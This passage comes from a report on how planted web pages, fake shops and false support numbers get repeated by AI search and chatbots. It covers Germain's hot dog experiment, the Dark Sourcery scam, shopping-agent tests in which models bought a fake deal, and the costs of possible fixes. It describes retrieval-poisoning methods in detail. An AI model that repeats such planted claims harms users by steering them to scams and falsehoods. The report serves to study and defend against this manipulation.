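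Visible falsehoods are harder to classify. Google forbids generating many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, a rule that might cover the 13 posts that Liu and colleagues bought for $14. But Germain wrote a single original article with no hidden text. It fits the general definition because he published it to see whether AI tools would repeat it, but Google would have had to work out that purpose from a page he presented as a serious ranking.

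The same problem arises with companies that rank themselves first on their own blogs. Google publishes a guide for website owners on how to succeed in AI Overviews and AI Mode, so wanting to appear in an AI answer is not spam in itself. An honest comparison of accounting software and a rigged one can have the same headline, layout and winner, and Google has to distinguish them before it can penalise the rigged one.

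Google may rank a site lower or remove it from search results if the site breaks Google's rules. It finds violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Since Google's AI features rely on its ordinary ranking systems, a penalty should also keep a page out of many AI answers. Search Engine Land's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that Google may act against sites that use spam tactics to get a brand into those answers.

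The penalties apply only to Google Search. They might also affect the Gemini app, which takes its results from Google, but ChatGPT or Perplexity could keep using a page that Google had dropped.

One penalty also depends on the user's location. Google objects to pages that an outside company places on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking, such as a casino advertisement on a medical site. Outside the European Economic Area, Google's reviewers can penalise the page directly. Inside the area, Google may only treat the page as separate from the rest of the site and rank it on its own merits. A planted page could therefore appear in an AI answer in Paris after Google had penalised it in New York, although it would no longer benefit from its host's reputation.

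### The BBC's follow-up

Germain returned to the subject for the BBC in May. ForkLog's *Google Intensifies Efforts Against AI Search Manipulation* says Google tightened its policy following his experiment. The timing makes a connection plausible, but Google's only stated reason was to clarify the scope of its rules.

Germain wrote that ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI answers had given biased answers on health and personal finance. *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* (Ticong, 2026) mentions medical supplements and retirement among the subjects. These examples are more worrying than the hot dog championship because people act on such answers. They are also harder to interpret than a made-up event with only one possible source, because a biased answer about supplements could draw on dozens of promotional pages that nobody wrote with chatbots in mind.

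Ticong's account does not compare answers from before and after 15 May. It does not identify any assistant that began to mention spam or stopped recommending self-promoting companies, or any new false claim that got through after the announcement. It is good evidence that the BBC still considered the problem serious in May, but readers can learn very little from it about whether the policy worked.

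A retest could use ChatGPT as a comparison, because Google's policy does not apply to it. Suppose a tester had collected 50 product questions for which both Google and ChatGPT cited a company's own list, and had asked each one 20 times before the announcement and 20 times a few months later. If the self-promoting companies disappeared only from Google's answers, Google's enforcement would be a likely explanation. If they disappeared from both, something else had probably changed, such as the companies' pages.

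Lily Ray told the BBC that until better systems exist, users should assume they are "being manipulated". Ray runs a consultancy on AI search, so she knows the field well but also earns money from concern about it. Her advice makes sense for someone choosing a supplement, but a test of news questions that summer suggests it goes too far as a rule for every question.

### Tests from August to November

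In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. They put the questions to popular chatbots and the largest search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well". The AI summaries above search results warranted more caution, depending on the product.

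This result is consistent with the earlier ones, because an assistant can handle state propaganda well and still repeat a false claim from a hobbyist's website. Pro-Kremlin sites publish a great deal, and at least one has used AI to publish more, so the assistants had plenty of false material to find. But false stories about wars and elections also attract reporters and fact-checkers, and some of these stories had been circulating for eight months. On its first day, Germain's championship had no reporting or fact-checks to contradict it.

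Tests of shopping advice gave worse results. According to ConsumerAffairs (2026), the marketing agency Fractl found that AI models recommended a fictional company in "up to 100%" of test runs. That figure is the worst result, and the average could be far lower. Fractl could also benefit if companies worry about their standing with chatbots.

Fractl also found that roughly half of the recommended brands changed when its researchers asked the same question twice. A company that appears in an answer in April but not in a June retest may therefore have dropped out by chance.

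Google also updated its spam detection on 24 June, according to Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge*. The same article describes a Cornell Tech preprint in which short planted texts got recommendations into 38% to 51% of sessions with AI research agents. It reports that the researchers knew of no reliable defence that did not also make results worse.

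In November, *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) described a test that sent nine models Christmas shopping 6,156 times. The models bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time, and only Claude Opus never did. If all nine shopped equally often, the other eight averaged about 42%.

Claude's result is easier to interpret here than in the hot dog test, where it might never have found Germain's page. Manic used made-up listings instead of live search, so a failure to find the deal can't explain Claude's result. For the same reason, the 37% doesn't measure how often a shopper's assistant would come across such a deal on the web.

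### Risky shops in answers to shoppers

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, measured how often assistants show shoppers a bad website. In September 2026 it worked with Gauge, which analyses AI search, to ask ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands. The questions included where to buy a brand online, whether it ships abroad and what its regional websites are. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports 2,265 answers per service, which works out to 15 per brand.

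Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's included at least one risky site. Across all three services, 57% of the answers containing a risky site recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned about it.

ChatGPT included a warning in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT et Gemini peuvent vous diriger vers de faux sites marchands* wrongly describes this figure as ChatGPT's share of all the warnings. The percentages imply that roughly 610 answers contained a risky site and about 55 of those included a warning, about 43 of them from ChatGPT. Perplexity and Gemini together warned in about 3% of their answers with a risky site, though rounding makes that figure uncertain.

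Gemini was still the least likely to show shoppers a risky site without a warning, doing so in about 4% of its answers, compared with 6% of ChatGPT's and nearly 15% of Perplexity's. For these questions, leaving out bad shops protected people more than warning about them did.

Podqi examined 4,437 web domains and classed 718 as risky, of which 367 were dead and 351 were suspected fakes. A dead site can't defraud shoppers, although a criminal could later register its address. The 15% for Perplexity is therefore not the share of answers that would have led to fraud. Podqi also wrote the questions itself instead of collecting them from shoppers, and it sells protection against the problem it was measuring.

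Questions about regional websites and shipping abroad produced a risky site 16% of the time, the highest rate of any question type. Daily Pakistan's *Online Shopping through ChatGPT could lead Users to Scam Websites, study warns* reports that the assistants sometimes presented a regional shop for a brand that had none in that country. This resembles the data voids in the planted-page tests. A sandal maker without a Dutch website is unlikely to publish a page saying so, so the best match for a question about its Dutch website may be a page on a fake one.

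ID.nl's *Slecht winkeladvies door ChatGPT en Gemini* reports that risky sites appeared about half as often in answers about well-known brands as in answers about smaller ones. A fake page about a well-known brand has more genuine pages to compete with, though Podqi did not test whether this caused the difference.

Podqi measured exposure to bad shops, not the effect of planted text. A fake shop's owner may have built it to catch people using ordinary search engines, without thinking about chatbots. An assistant can also link to the shop without repeating any of its text. Podqi reported one round of testing, so its figures can't show whether assistants had improved since Google's announcement in May.

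OpenAI said it was still working to keep potentially misleading sites out of shopping results. Google replied that Gemini can make mistakes and shows links so that users can check its answers. These links offer poor protection because they often lead to the fake shop itself.

### False support numbers

The clearest evidence that criminals already use planted claims is a campaign that the security vendor Vigilance Security described in September 2026 and called Dark Sourcery. The attackers publish false phone numbers, email addresses and login pages for well-known companies in forum posts, reviews, PDF files and imitation help pages. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cancel a flight may then get the attackers' phone number.

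Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* reports that the scam targeted 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Citi. People who call one of the scam's phone numbers reach a professional-sounding call centre that offers to help, then charges far more than the real company would.

The researchers called some of the numbers. According to Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima*, the people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and the conversation could then turn to card details. These calls are better evidence of misuse than the count of brands because they show that someone was waiting to profit from the false numbers.

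The campaign's size is much less certain. IlSoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* points out that the figure of 374 comes from the vendor's own research, not an independent count. It counts the brands the attackers imitated, so it doesn't show how often an assistant gave out a false phone number, and nobody knows how many people called one.

Netcraft, another security vendor, does give a rate for a related risk in *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*. It asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and shops, and found malicious links in 1.7% of the answers.

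The Dark Sourcery researchers told Google and OpenAI what they had found. Google replied that misleading AI answers were "out of scope" for its programme that pays people to report security flaws. That rule is defensible, since nobody broke into Google's systems. The team the researchers had contacted offered them no remedy, but the refusal does not mean that Google tolerates false numbers. Its spam policy had explicitly banned attempts to manipulate its AI answers since May, and Google takes spam reports through a separate form.

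OpenAI closed the report as "not reproducible" because answers vary from one query to the next. That variation is a poor reason to dismiss a scam. If one answer in ten contains a false number, an employee who asks three times has a 73% chance of never seeing it, while a thousand customers asking the same question would get about a hundred false numbers.

### Three repairs and what they cost

A company that wants to stop its assistant from repeating planted pages like Germain's article can remove the pages it knows about, withhold an AI answer when there is little evidence, or tell the user that only one source exists.

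If Google had removed Germain's hot dog article from its index, its AI Overviews would have stopped finding it once any stored copies expired. His article about hula-hooping traffic cops would have stayed unless Google had removed his whole website, including his honest pages. Removal also comes late, since the hot dog article reached AI answers within a day, long before a reviewer was likely to hear of it.

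The scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT linking to fake copies of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, and OpenAI removed the reported copies from its search index, according to TechSpot. This protects later customers from those copies, but a criminal can put another at a new address. The false support numbers are even harder to remove. Globes reports thousands of new posts a day, some of them on university and government sites, and says that archived copies still reach assistants after a site deletes the original.

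Removal harms truthful small sites only when reviewers make a mistake, but the harm is then severe, because the site loses its place in ordinary search results as well as in AI answers.

Withholding the AI answer would have worked on the first day. Google would have noticed that a single page supported the whole story and shown only its ordinary list of links, leaving users to judge the article themselves.

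This repair would treat many honest sites the same way. Suppose a village clock museum's website is the only page that gives its opening hours. Google would no longer put the hours in an AI answer, but it would still list the site, which might even get more visits as a result. A chatbot that shows no list of results would have to reply that it couldn't find enough information, and the museum would lose a visitor.

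A rule that requires several sources also favours people who can produce them, including attackers who buy a batch of posts, as Liu and colleagues did. It puts the museum's volunteer at a disadvantage, because he or she has one page and no reason to write another.

If the chatbots had disclosed that they had only one source, users would still have seen Germain's claim but would have known that it rested on his word alone. His line "this is not satire" would then have made no difference. In the Abu Dhabi trial, assistants already added a warning or hedge to about a quarter of the answers that used a planted page.

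Invented numbers show how the costs differ. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 questions for which it can find only one page. The page is truthful in 950 cases and planted in 50, and the company has already identified ten of the planted ones:

| Repair | False answers stopped | True answers lost | Answers with a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove known pages | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold the AI answer | 50 | 950 | 0 |
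| Name the only source | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Naming the source seems to have little downside in this table, but a notice that is unnecessary 95% of the time may teach people to ignore it. The assistant could reduce this problem by considering what the author gains from the claim. A museum is the natural source for its own opening hours and has no reason to lie about them, so a plain link is enough. A reporter who calls himself a champion, or a clinic that calls itself the best in Turkey, has an obvious interest in being believed, and the answer should mention that interest.

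The assistant would also have to recognise when sites have copied a claim, as other sites did with Ray's invented Google update, and count the copies as one source.

None of this would help much when attackers have published a false number for an airline on many pages and a reliable source already exists. An assistant should take the number from the airline's own website, however many other pages disagree. Podqi similarly advises shoppers to start from a brand's main website and look there for a link to a regional shop. An assistant could do the same before telling anyone that the shop exists.
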